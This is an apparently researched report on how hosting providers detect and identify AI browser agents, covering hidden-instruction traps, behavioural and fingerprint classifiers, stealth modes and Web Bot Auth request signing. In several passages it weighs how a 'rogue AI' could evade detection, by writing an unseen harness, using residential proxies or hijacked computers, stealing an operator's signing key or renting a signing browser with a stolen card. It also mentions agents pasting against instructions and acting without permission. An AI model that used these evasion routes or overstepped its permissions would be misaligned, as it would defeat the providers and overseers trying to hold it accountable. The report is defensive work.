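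Two other ways of hiding an instruction caught almost no agents, and instructions to reveal the agent's own prompt caught none. The successful trap also required less of the agent than the other two did, only a passing mention in a final comment, so the hiding place may not fully explain why it worked.

An invisible checkbox worked against a wider range of agents. Browser Use's commercial agent ticked it on every run, the three set-ups with open-weight models ticked it on 50% to 70% of runs, and ChatGPT's agent ticked it on 3%. Pasting revealed ChatGPT's agent and Perplexity's Comet, which both tried to paste on every run, against their instructions. No single check caught all nine set-ups, so Rilla and colleagues recommend using several at once.

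All four commercial agents could view images of the page, while the five set-ups that followed the hidden instruction worked only from its code. A year earlier, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommended such traps but noted that most advanced agents already filtered out fields with suspicious styling. Hidden text therefore looks like a good way to catch basic agents but not capable ones. It could also misidentify blind customers as agents, because screen readers work from the page's code and may read the hidden text aloud.

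A probe does not have to be hidden. Kang and colleagues built a page on which a button appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Of their six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Another page tested whether visitors would wait for a confirmation that appeared a few seconds after a click. Four agents skipped that page in all 30 runs, but the delay may not have been the reason. The page was last on the list, and the researchers think those agents had planned which pages to visit in advance and left out the last one.

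Newer probes require an agent to reveal identifying information before it can get something it is trying to obtain. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services for agents that carry out cyberattacks. To get what looked like valuable credentials, an agent had to name its model or write a short piece of text, such as a justification for a change. The researchers used these answers to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The writing still helped identify the model when they told agents to give a false name. They found that ordinary hidden instructions were unreliable against the most advanced models and also alerted the agent to the trap.

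A hosting company could borrow the idea by asking new customers to describe in their own words what the server is for. In the survey, free-text answers separated agents from people more clearly than timing or self-ratings did. But Pasquini and colleagues were trying to identify which model was behind an attack, and they didn't have to distinguish it from human customers. Many people now ask a chatbot to write their forms and emails, so a person may be running the account even when the style of the text shows that a model wrote it.

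### How two weak signals make a stronger one

No layer is reliable enough alone, so detectors combine them. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents and 900 are people.

Suppose that a site's visitors are 100 agents and 900 people, and that 40% of the agents and 10% of the people connect from a data centre. That signal flags 40 agents and 90 people, so a flagged visitor has a 31% chance of being an agent. Suppose also that 60% of the agents and 10% of the people fill in a form without pressing any keys, as people do when they use a password manager. That signal flags 60 agents and 90 people, so a flagged visitor has a 40% chance of being an agent. A provider that acted on either signal alone would be wrong more often than right.

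Now count the visitors who show both. If the signals are independent, 24 agents do (40% of 60%) and only 9 people do (10% of 10%). The chance that such a visitor is an agent is 24 out of 33, or 73%. In general, each signal multiplies the odds by how much more common it is among agents:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid A,B)}{P(\text{person}\mid A,B)}=\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{person})}\times\frac{P(A\mid \text{agent})}{P(A\mid \text{person})}\times\frac{P(B\mid \text{agent})}{P(B\mid \text{person})}$$

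Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and the two signals multiply them by 4 and by 6, which gives 24 to 9. However, requiring both signals misses 76 of the 100 agents.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Suppose the people connecting from data centres are mostly office workers whose employer gives them both a VPN and a password manager. If half of them show the second signal, 45 people show both instead of 9, and the chance falls to 35%, which is lower than with the second signal alone.

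Classifiers can learn such dependencies from examples. A random forest, the type that Fayolle and colleagues report, consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts visits by a series of questions and then votes on how to classify them. The forest can learn that two facts are suspicious together even if each is innocent alone. Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac and then pasted with Ctrl+V. Both are common, but Mac users paste with Cmd+V.

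Fayolle and colleagues' classifier identified the right tool on 59.6% of visits using only the network address, 45.4% using only the JA4 fingerprint, and 80.6% using both. Skyvern helps show why the combination did better. It often had the same fingerprint as Chrome on the researchers' laptops, so the fingerprint alone could not separate them. The network address could, because Skyvern's traffic came through American home connections and the laptops were on a university network.

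### Three measurements from 2026

Fayolle and colleagues studied whether agents get past existing defences and whether they leave enough traces to be recognised anyway. They built nine test sites, each with a different defence or combination of defences, plus an unprotected one for comparison. The defences ranged from a file containing a request for bots to stay away to CAPTCHAs, proof of work and Cloudflare's free products. In January and February they recorded 1,449 visits. Six agents made 1,079 of these, older scripts and automation tools made 330, and people made 40.

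OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, passed every test with either of two Claude models, and Claude's browser extension did so with one of them. Some failures in other setups were refusals, including 20 times when the extension declined to attempt one CAPTCHA. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking mode even let cURL through, a simple download tool that identified itself by name. The researchers, who tested from university addresses, concluded that this mode blocks only traffic from known data centres.

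The same visits were nevertheless easy to tell apart afterwards. The classifier identified the right tool 93.1% of the time using browser properties and headers, and 99.3% of the time using all layers together. The agents had left plenty of evidence that the deployed defences were not using.

Wang and colleagues concentrated on behaviour. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on a site of their own, where the agents booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and replied to a forum thread. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the visits given a label deserved it) with recall (how many of the visits that deserved a label received it):

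$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Browser properties alone scored 0.82, and behaviour alone scored 0.999. Browser properties did worse mainly because three of the agents had identical properties when they ran on the same computer.

The researchers also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare had probably recognised a declared agent rather than detected a hidden one. For Claude and Comet, Cloudflare blocked some requests from the companies' own servers, but the agent in the local browser still finished its task. Similarly, Cloudflare stopped none of the nine set-ups that Rilla and colleagues tested, although they had earlier dropped Skyvern because it could not get past Cloudflare.

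The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare. The researchers had trained their classifier on those seven agents and that one site, whereas Cloudflare's product, which they tested in its free version, has to work on millions of sites without turning away human visitors.

Kang and colleagues combined the layers in a system called MARK. They ran six agents 30 times each through a set of small web pages and had 30 people do the same. They also ran three traditional crawlers, which simply download pages, 30 times each. MARK identified every agent and person correctly using either behaviour or all the layers together. After only three requests, when there was little behaviour to observe, its F1 score was just above 60%.

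| What the classifier saw | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.596 | – | – |
| TLS greeting | 0.454 | – | 0.767 |
| Headers | – | – | 0.820 |
| Timing of requests | – | – | 0.857 |
| Browser properties | 0.931 | 0.822 | – |
| Behaviour | – | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| All layers used | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

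All these scores measure whether the classifier named the right tool, which is harder in one way than the provider's task. Mistaking Claude for Gemini counts as an error, but it would not matter to a provider who only wants to know whether the visitor is a person. MARK could not recognise Gemini at all from its greeting or its headers, because they were nearly identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT. MARK still scored 0.97 and 0.95 on recognising people from the same evidence.

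### How far the scores carry over

The provider's task is harder in most other ways, and the evidence is weakest on human visitors. The 40 human visits recorded by Fayolle and colleagues came from two Linux laptops. The classifier was trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, so each test included only about eight human visits. Even if all 40 visits had come from independent visitors and been classified correctly, the classifier's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 7%, which no hosting company would accept without knowing more.

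All 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. This protected the participants' privacy, but it means that the network-layer data labelled "human" partly reflected that laptop. The researchers checked for this by removing the features most likely to identify a particular machine or connection. The F1 score from greetings fell from 0.744 to 0.711, and the score from headers fell from 0.790 to 0.741. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the combined score stayed at 100% only because the behavioural data were already sufficient.

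One weakness of the behaviour score is that it depends partly on how the test pages were designed. MARK's features included which of these pages a visitor had reached and whether it had completed certain actions. Four agents always skipped the same page and only two ever found the hover button, so some of the difference in behaviour came from pages designed to bring it out. An ordinary sign-up form would give MARK fewer behavioural signals.

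The 56 students are the best human sample of the three, since they used their own computers. But the agents ran on the researchers' computers or in the cloud, so a classifier could partly separate agents from people by recognising their machines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of overlap in their data doesn't mean there would be none in practice. Undergraduates are also likely to be quick, conventional users of a keyboard and mouse. People who dictate text may produce no keystrokes, and people who navigate by keyboard may produce no mouse movement, so a detector trained on students could easily mistake them for agents.

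Wang and colleagues ran the most useful check on these results themselves. They trained the classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third. The score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser properties added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Behaviour was the strongest evidence in the original test, but it depended heavily on what the visitor was doing. A provider would therefore have to collect examples on its own pages, and perhaps again after each redesign.

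All three classifiers were also tested only on agents that appeared in their training data. A classifier of this kind has to give every visitor one of the labels it has learned, so it will label a new agent as one of the known agents or as a person. None of the studies measured how often new agents would be labelled as people. Wang and colleagues hope that the broad differences, such as the missing mouse movement, will carry over to agents they did not test, which is plausible for agents with similar harnesses. A convincing test would leave some agents out of the training data and then test the classifier on them months later, among ordinary customers using their own devices.

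These classifiers mainly recognise the harness. Kang and colleagues ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could still tell them apart every time. This helps providers because a popular harness may keep behaving the same way when its users switch to a newer model. But a rogue AI could choose a harness that no provider has seen, or write one. Detection would then work only if the differences remained despite the agent's attempts to remove them. None of the three studies tested this with an agent that knew what the detector was measuring.

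### Agents in the cloud and agents in the user's browser

Agents are much easier to recognise when they run in the cloud. Their operator typically copies one virtual machine for every user, so thousands of visits share the same screen size, unusual number of processor cores and opening TLS message. Fayolle and colleagues identified ChatGPT Agent without error using only the JA4 fingerprint of that message. When they combined the message with the IP address, they identified all the cloud agents without error.

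An agent in the user's own browser inherits almost everything from the user, including the home IP address, an ordinary Chrome greeting, fonts and screen. In the same study, local agents remained hard to separate when the classifier saw only the address and greeting. Browser properties accounted for most of the remaining separation, and some of those reflected how each agent had set up its browser. Wang and colleagues found that Claude's extension, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas browser had exactly the same browser fingerprint on the same Mac. A provider that sees identical fingerprints has to rely on behaviour instead.

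Local agents are also the most likely to have a user nearby who asked for the work. A rogue AI would more likely run on servers it had rented or broken into, so it would start with the disadvantages of a cloud agent. It could reduce them by renting residential proxies, as Browser Use and Skyvern already do, or by working from a computer it had taken over.

Several products offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide the signs of automation, but it often makes the automation easier to detect. Fayolle and colleagues tested two such products, and each failed two checks in stealth mode that it had passed in normal mode. Crawl4AI, an open-source tool for collecting web pages, failed Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile. Browser Use's cloud agent failed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's bot-blocking mode.

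The causes were fairly mundane. Crawl4AI's stealth mode replaced the browser's stated version with an older one, invented a page that the visitor had supposedly come from, and reported a permission setting that does not exist in real browsers. Each change hid a sign of automation or imitated a human trait, but did not match the rest of the fingerprint. Browser Use's stealth mode sent its traffic from data centres instead of the home connections its normal mode used, though the researchers could not tell whether this was deliberate. Neither product's stealth mode changed the TLS greeting much.

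Stealth did help once, when Cloudflare's bot-blocking mode stopped ordinary Crawl4AI but let the stealth version through. The tests show that a disguise has to be consistent across every layer, and that commercial products were failing to do this in early 2026. They covered only two products in one month, so they can't show that disguise always backfires. Providers should be careful about treating every inconsistency as a sign of an agent, because people who use privacy tools also alter what their browsers report.

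ChatGPT Agent, one of the two easiest agents to recognise in that study, did not seriously try to hide. It had an unusual screen and 13 processor cores, and it sent a cryptographic signature that identified it.

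## The case for agents that sign their requests

OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests so that any website can check that they came from its agent. People who favour signing want all honest agents to work this way. Operators could then prove which requests are theirs, and a provider would not have to look for traces that software leaves by accident.

Unlike any kind of fingerprinting, signing practically never leads a site to mistake a person for an agent, because no human customer's browser will produce OpenAI's signature by chance. It also works on API requests, which browser checks can't cover. But it identifies only declared agents, since an operator who wants an agent to go unnoticed can leave the signature off.

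### What signing replaces

Well-behaved bots have long identified themselves in the user-agent header, the line of a request in which software gives its name. But any program can put any name there, and scrapers sometimes pose as Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to get past a site's defences. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* quotes Google's Martin Splitt warning that "not everyone who claims to be Googlebot actually is Googlebot."

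Agents also have an innocent reason to give a misleading name, since many of them control an ordinary browser and keep its name so that pages display properly. In *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, Willison (2025) logged a visit from ChatGPT's agent in which one header described Chrome on a Mac and another gave the operating system as Linux.

A site can check the name a visitor gives against the visitor's network address, which is much harder to fake. Some operators publish lists of the addresses their bots use. This works for a company with its own network, but an agent company usually rents servers. Its addresses then belong to a cloud provider, which may share them among many customers and reassign them later. Cloudflare says that several companies' programs can send traffic from the same address on its own service. An operator could buy addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a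 bad reputation from a previous owner.

A related check is reverse DNS, in which the site looks up the name registered for an IP address. Willison did this for a visitor that called itself Yandex's crawler and got a name ending in `spider.yandex.com`. Whoever controls an address also chooses its registered name, so a careful site then checks that the name leads back to the same address. An agent on a rented server will usually have a name that belongs to the hosting company, so the site learns little about the agent.

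Operators could also agree a secret password with each website, but an agent that visits the whole web would need too many of them. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* says that recognising even well-behaved bots is guesswork that needs constant maintenance, and recommends relying on at least two factors. Akamai has a commercial interest in this description because it sells that maintenance, but the description fits the evidence.

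### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is the draft internet standard for signing automated requests. The current text is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. The standard uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The agent's operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones.

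1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory, a small file on its own website. The file normally sits at a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so a server that knows the operator's domain knows where to look.
2. Before it sends a request, the agent selects the parts to sign. It has to include the domain name of the site it is visiting (called `@authority`) or the full address of the page. It also has to include the `Signature-Agent` header, which gives the location of its key directory.
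3. The agent adds a creation time, an expiry time, a key identifier and a tag. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The key identifier is a digest of the public key, and the tag, always `web-bot-auth`, separates these signatures from those that software makes for other purposes.
4. The agent signs all of this with the private key and puts the result in a `Signature` header. Another header, `Signature-Input`, lists what it signed.
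5. The server reads `Signature-Agent`, fetches the directory, finds the key that matches the identifier and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory so that it can check later requests without fetching it again.

The draft includes a sample request, in which an agent fetches one page from a website. It contains these parts:

| Part of the request | Value in the sample | Does the signature cover it? |
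|---|---|---|
| Method | `GET` (fetch a page) | No |
| Page | `/path/to/resource` | No |
| Site | `origin.example.com` | Yes |
| Location of the key directory | `https://signer.example.com` | Yes |
| Creation time | `1700000000` | Yes |
| Expiry time | `1700011111` | Yes |
| Key identifier | `ba3e64==` | Yes |
| Tag | `web-bot-auth` | Yes |
| Signature | `abc==` | – |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours. The `abc==` is a placeholder for the signature. A real one made with Ed25519, a common method, is 88 characters long.

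The agent doesn't sign the request as a whole. It composes a short text, $B$, that contains the name of the site, the location of the key directory and everything in `Signature-Input`. The server composes the same text, $B'$, from the request that it received. It accepts the signature $\sigma$ at time $t$ only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\text{accept} = [\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, B', \sigma)] \times [t_{\text{created}} \leq t \leq t_{\text{expires}}]$$

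If anybody changes a signed part on the way, $B'$ differs from $B$ and the first condition fails. Changes to the rest of the request don't affect this condition. The sample signs very little, whereas in the real request that Willison recorded in August 2025, ChatGPT's agent signed the page's path and the method (whether it was fetching a page or submitting something) as well as the site's name. The signature was valid for an hour and included a nonce, a random value that the agent should use only once.

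| Change to the request | Draft's sample | ChatGPT's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to another site | Fails | Fails |
| Different key directory claimed | Fails | Fails |
| Later expiry time written in | Fails | Fails |
| Sent unchanged after expiry | Fails | Fails |
| Different page requested | Passes | Fails |
| Fetching changed to submitting | Passes | Fails |
| Body added or changed | Passes | Passes |
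| Exact copy sent again before expiry | Passes | Passes, unless the site remembers nonces |

Suppose a dishonest shop receives a signed request from ChatGPT's agent and forwards it to a bank to pass as the agent. The check fails because the bank puts its own name into $B'$, while the agent signed the shop's name. If somebody keeps the request and sends it to the shop again the next day, the signature still matches the text, but the request has expired. Changing the expiry time would break the match, because the agent signed that too.

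The most important gap for a provider is that the signature need not cover the body of a request, which usually carries the contents of a form or an order. Encryption keeps strangers on the network from reading or altering the body, but a compromised machine between the agent and the provider, such as a proxy, could change an order for one server into an order for fifty without invalidating the signature. An agent can prevent this by also signing a digest of the body. Meunier and Major leave that optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A hosting company that takes orders from agents would be wise to require the digest, and the protocol lets a site ask an agent to sign again with more of the request covered.

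The other gap is that someone could copy a signed request exactly and send it again. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, notes that Cloudflare does not check whether it has seen a nonce before, and so recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

A server can also misidentify an agent because of how it stores keys. An attacker could publish a key on their own domain and send the server one signed request, so that the server saves the key. The attacker could then sign another request with the same key but give ChatGPT's directory as its source. A server that searches its saved keys by identifier alone would validate the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the directory's address and the key together.

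Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to cancel one. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each server keeps accepting it until the server's saved copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory lets servers keep a copy for a day. A rogue AI that stole an operator's private key could probably pass as that operator's agent for at least that long, and for longer if nobody noticed the theft. This is a realistic worry because the models in July's break-in found working login credentials that other people had left exposed.

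### From web payments to a draft standard

The idea of signing web requests is older than AI agents. W3C's *HTTP Signatures draft published at IETF* announced an early version in 2013, which its designers wanted for payments on the web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, later took up the idea in a working group draft, *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), and published the finished standard as RFC 9421 in February 2024.

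RFC 9421 specifies how to sign parts of a web request, but not which parts to sign or where a website with no prior connection to the signer can find the key. Web Bot Auth specifies both for bots.

In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed signed requests, along with an alternative called request mTLS, in which an agent would prove its identity with a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection, before it sent any request. Browsers already support such certificates, but a person who has none gets a confusing error when a site asks for one. To avoid this, Cloudflare proposed a new flag that an agent could use to announce that it had a certificate. The company preferred signatures because RFC 9421 already existed and because changing how a site handles requests is easier than changing how it handles encryption. By then OpenAI was signing all requests from Operator, the predecessor of ChatGPT's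 agent.

Cloudflare began using the method long before it was a standard. On 1 July 2025 it started accepting signatures in its verified bots programme, a list of bots it has vetted. On the same day, as Rijo points out, it launched a scheme that lets websites charge AI crawlers, and a site has to identify a crawler before it can charge it.

A separate category for "signed agents" followed on 28 August. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for joining. The agent generally takes its instructions from an end user, whereas a crawler works for the company that runs it. The agent or the remote browser it uses signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. The agent must also comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT's agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out browsers in the cloud, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

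The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, but for about ten months the group had no document of its own. Cloudflare and others were already running the protocol on live traffic during that time. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) records that the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, and this version lapses in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

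*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), an earlier version of the text, only recommended that an agent state where its keys were. The current version requires this and identifies the agent by the address of its key directory rather than by the key. An operator can now replace its keys regularly without losing the record it has built up with each site.

### Who signs and who checks

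OpenAI has gone furthest in signing its agent's requests. It signs those from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, and four companies that protect or host websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) check the signatures automatically. Site owners on Vercel don't have to configure anything to let the agent in. At launch, however, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so the best-documented declared agent could not yet become a hosting company's customer.

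Google is more cautious. Google's *Changelog* dates its guidance to May 2026, and *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google is testing signatures on some of the AI agents it hosts. It does not yet sign every request from those agents. It advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings alongside signatures, and to fall back on address checks when a request is unsigned. Decades of systems and policies are built on the older methods, and Google wants to change them slowly. Its caution is unlikely to reflect hostility to the idea, since one of the draft's two authors works at Google.

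Amazon offers signing to customers who rent its AgentCore browser for their own agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents signing as a way to complete automated tasks with fewer interruptions. AWS's documentation page, *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth*, warns that not all websites will recognise a signed agent and that any site may still block or slow one down. Support can also lapse. The bot-detection company Fingerprint publishes a list of the bots it recognises, the *Detectable Bots Directory*, where it describes signed detection for AgentCore as "temporarily paused".

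Firms that stand between websites and their visitors do most of the signature checking. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes the usual arrangement, in which Akamai verifies the signature on its own servers and the customer decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. A site can also check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek does for ChatGPT's agent at its own gateway. SeatGeek's engineers made several small errors at first, such as including the part of an address after the question mark where the standard leaves it out. They found the mistakes by feeding real requests into Cloudflare's free reference software and comparing the results.

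Payment companies have adopted the same foundation. Rijo reports that Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare in October 2025 on schemes that let shops recognise shopping agents.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key signed the listed parts of a request, and that the matching public key was in the directory at a certain address. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it requests.

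Companies that sell signing sometimes promise more than a signature can show. Browserbase announced that Web Bot Auth would let it assert the "good intentions" of its customers' agents in a cryptographically secure way. The signature shows only that the assertion came from Browserbase. Browserbase can vouch for its customers if it knows them well, but it has to get that knowledge some other way.

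A rogue AI could register a domain, publish a key there and sign its requests correctly from the first day, without breaking any cryptography. Meunier and Major accept this, and that an agent can abandon one address and start again at another, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A signature from an unknown domain therefore gives a site about as much reason to trust the sender as an email from that domain would.

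The rogue AI could also rent a browser from a company that signs its requests. According to Rijo, Amazon signs AgentCore's traffic with a key that belongs to the service, and plans keys for individual customers later. Until then, a valid AgentCore signature shows a provider that the request came through Amazon's browser, but any of Amazon's customers could have sent it, including a rogue AI using a stolen card. The provider could at least ask Amazon, which should have records of who rented the browser. This may be the most useful thing about signatures against a rogue AI, though it depends on how quickly the browser's operator answers and how well it knows its customers.

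By design, the signature does not identify the user. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a service, since a personal key would let websites track a person across sites. The signature also does not show whether the agent had permission to act, so the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could have sent that request with a valid signature.

Adding more signatures to a request doesn't prove delegation. In one example from Meunier and Major's draft, a user called Alice has an agent that works through a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can verify both signatures and see that the browser passed on something the agent had signed, but it can't tell whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a future document.

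A missing signature proves even less, because nearly all human visitors send unsigned requests too. How a provider should treat agents that never sign is a separate problem.

### One user behind a shared agent

ChatGPT's agent makes requests for many people, and all of them carry OpenAI's signature. Cloudflare's public entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, labels the agent an "intermediary", meaning that end users may control what it does. If one user starts guessing passwords, a site that blocks the signature also blocks everyone else who uses the agent. Cloudflare acknowledged this problem in an earlier post, using an example in which the innocent users were trying to order pizza.

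Cloudflare returned to the subject on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*. It gives the example of a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients, which Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells. When one client has Ezra try out passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, so the other three clients lose their access too. If a purchase is disputed, the shop can't show which client ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra.

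Cloudflare's immediate answer is the Hashed User ID. When a customer logs in to a site, Cloudflare puts the username through a hash function, which turns it into a string that doesn't reveal the name:

$$\text{ID} = H(\text{domain}, \text{username})$$

The notation simplifies what Cloudflare describes as "per-domain identifiers generated by cryptographically hashing usernames". An account gets the same string on every visit to a given site, whichever address or agent it comes from, so the site can write a firewall rule against that string. The bank could block the client who was guessing passwords without blocking Ezra's other three clients.

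Cloudflare had introduced these identifiers by April 2026 to fight fraud. In the autumn it added a way to use them on personal agents, with a flag that shows whether such an agent made a particular login or sign-up. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) lists this among the controls that Cloudflare's customers could use the same week, although Biometric Update describes the product as still in early access.

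This is a sensible fix for a real problem, but it has limited use. The identifier represents an account, not a person, so a blocked user can return with a new username. It also requires a username, so it can't help with visitors who haven't logged in. A hosting company already knows which of its accounts is misbehaving and can suspend it without Cloudflare's help. Because each identifier is specific to one site, two hosting companies couldn't compare identifiers to discover that they shared a customer. This protects ordinary people's privacy, but it would equally protect a rogue AI with accounts at both companies.

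Cloudflare's larger plan, Trusted Agent Delegation, would have agents supply more information about their users. Cloudflare proposed it with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential. The plan has four levels. At the lowest, the site gets no information about the user and can assess only the agent. At the second, it can tell which requests belong to one session. At the third, it can recognise the same user across sessions, through an identifier from the operator or a third party. At the fourth, meant for risky actions, the site could require an identifier that stays with a person everywhere, which amounts to verifying people.

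The plan would also require operators to act against abusive users that sites report, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare intends to ask for evidence that an operator does this before it lists the operator's agent as verified. Users seem to expect something similar. In a poll of 2,026 American adults that Biometric Update cites, 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. The poll came from SEON, which sells fraud prevention, but the result is unsurprising.

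All of this depends on an operator who can receive a complaint and act on it. When a user misuses ChatGPT, that operator is OpenAI. A rogue AI that runs its own software has no such operator, so the duties would apply to it only when it worked through somebody else's service. The proposal is also at an early stage, and Rijo notes that the coalition has not named its members. The main argument covers only agents that run somewhere other than the user's device. Cloudflare deals separately with agents that run in a person's own browser, which are the hardest to detect.

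### Who decides which signatures count

Since anyone with a domain can sign, each site has to decide whose signatures deserve better treatment. Most sites will leave that decision to the company that filters their traffic. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) agrees that signing each request is the right long-term method, but objects that Cloudflare, one such company, has put itself in charge of both judging agents and letting them in, which strengthens its market position more than it helps an open web. Another complaint is that Cloudflare's programme is selective and requires a minimum volume of traffic, which an established company can reach more easily than somebody with a new agent.

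The objection has some basis in fact. An operator has to send Cloudflare a form and the address of its key directory before Cloudflare will count its signed requests as verified. Cloudflare also sells the filters that stop unverified bots, lets sites charge crawlers through its network, and runs a cloud browser that is on the list of signed agents. One of its engineers co-wrote the standard. None of this is improper, and somebody had to do the work, but a small agent company might reasonably worry about depending on a competitor for access to a large part of the web.

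Signing is voluntary, but the companies that filter traffic can make access harder for agents that don't sign. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) covers Cloudflare's August announcement of readable names for agents, added on top of Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare called the names optional but expects agents without an identity to do more to prove themselves.

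Defenders of the scheme reply that the protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper. A site and an agent need no earlier relationship or middleman, because the agent's first request includes the location of the key. Cloudflare pointed out in its original proposal that site owners could check signatures on their own machines, and SeatGeek has shown that this works. Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel compete with Cloudflare in parts of this business and verify the same signatures, so one company may accept an agent that another rejects.

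In October 2025 Cloudflare proposed a common format for registries, which are lists of agents and their key directories. The proposal included a kind of contact card on which an operator can state its name, purpose, expected request rate and contact details. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that whoever runs a website can choose which registries to consult. A university or a trade association could publish a registry, and a hosting company could use it instead of Cloudflare's.

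The reply is convincing about checking signatures, which any competent engineer can do for free, but weaker about judging agents, which carries most of the power. Meunier acknowledged in a 2025 draft that the difficulty with a public list is who controls entry to it, and a shared file format doesn't settle that. Cloudflare's own directory had passed 800 entries by November 2026, with around 50 more applications a week, and its standard advice to most sites is to let verified bots and agents in. Few small shops will study 800 entries and overrule that advice. Default settings at a handful of companies will probably decide how most of the web treats a new agent, even if every site is free to change them.

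For a provider worried about rogue AI, however, open registration is not clearly better. Anyone who can register a domain can use the protocol, so any protection comes from the people who vet applicants and remove those that misbehave. A registry with no entry requirements would be fair to small developers, but a rogue AI could join it in an afternoon. Strict requirements would keep out more impostors, along with some honest developers who can't meet them. Several competing registries, each with published rules and an appeals process, look like a reasonable compromise, but no registry of that kind has yet proved able to keep out bad applicants.

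## The case for verifying people or limiting accounts instead

Signing requests helps only with agents whose operators want them to be recognised. Some web security designers have concluded that providers will often be unable to tell whether a person or an agent is using an account, and should plan for that. They favour either asking for proof that a genuine device or a real person is behind the account, without learning whose account it is, or restricting what any account can do, regardless of who is using it.

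Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives a reason for verifying people or limiting accounts: websites want some bots and don't want some humans, so they mostly need to know what a visitor intends and how it behaves. Cloudflare still calls the ability to detect automation critical, but it no longer expects the distinction between people and bots to matter most.

### How a phone vouches for its user

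Device attestation relies on identifiers and protected code that a manufacturer builds into its hardware. With these, the manufacturer can certify what software a device is running. Apple has used attestation since 2022 for Private Access Tokens, which let people with an iPhone or Mac skip CAPTCHAs.

In *Private Access Tokens*, Tatoris and Guerreiro explain the exchange using the example of someone opening a website in Safari on an iPhone. Apple is the attester, which checks the device. Cloudflare protects the website and is also the issuer, which produces the token.

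1. The phone requests a page. The site refuses with the standard web error 401, as HTTP Toolkit shows, and adds a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The phone disguises ("blinds") a token request so that nobody can match it to the challenge, and sends it to Apple.
3. Apple checks that the device is genuine.
4. If the device passes, Apple asks Cloudflare's issuer for a token. The issuer signs the disguised request and returns it.
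5. The phone removes the disguise and sends the finished token to the site, which checks the signature and shows the page without a CAPTCHA.

The site receives confirmation that some device passed a check that the site's chosen issuer accepts. It also receives the visitor's IP address, as it would anyway. Apple knows the device but not which site the person is visiting. Cloudflare, which knows the site, receives no data about the device.

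Two visits by the same phone can't be linked through their tokens, because the issuer signs a number that it cannot read. Nonstrict's copy of a talk by Apple names the method as an RSA blind signature. In its textbook form, the phone picks the token's content $m$ and a random number $r$, and sends the issuer only a mixture of the two:

$$m' = m\,r^{e} \bmod N$$

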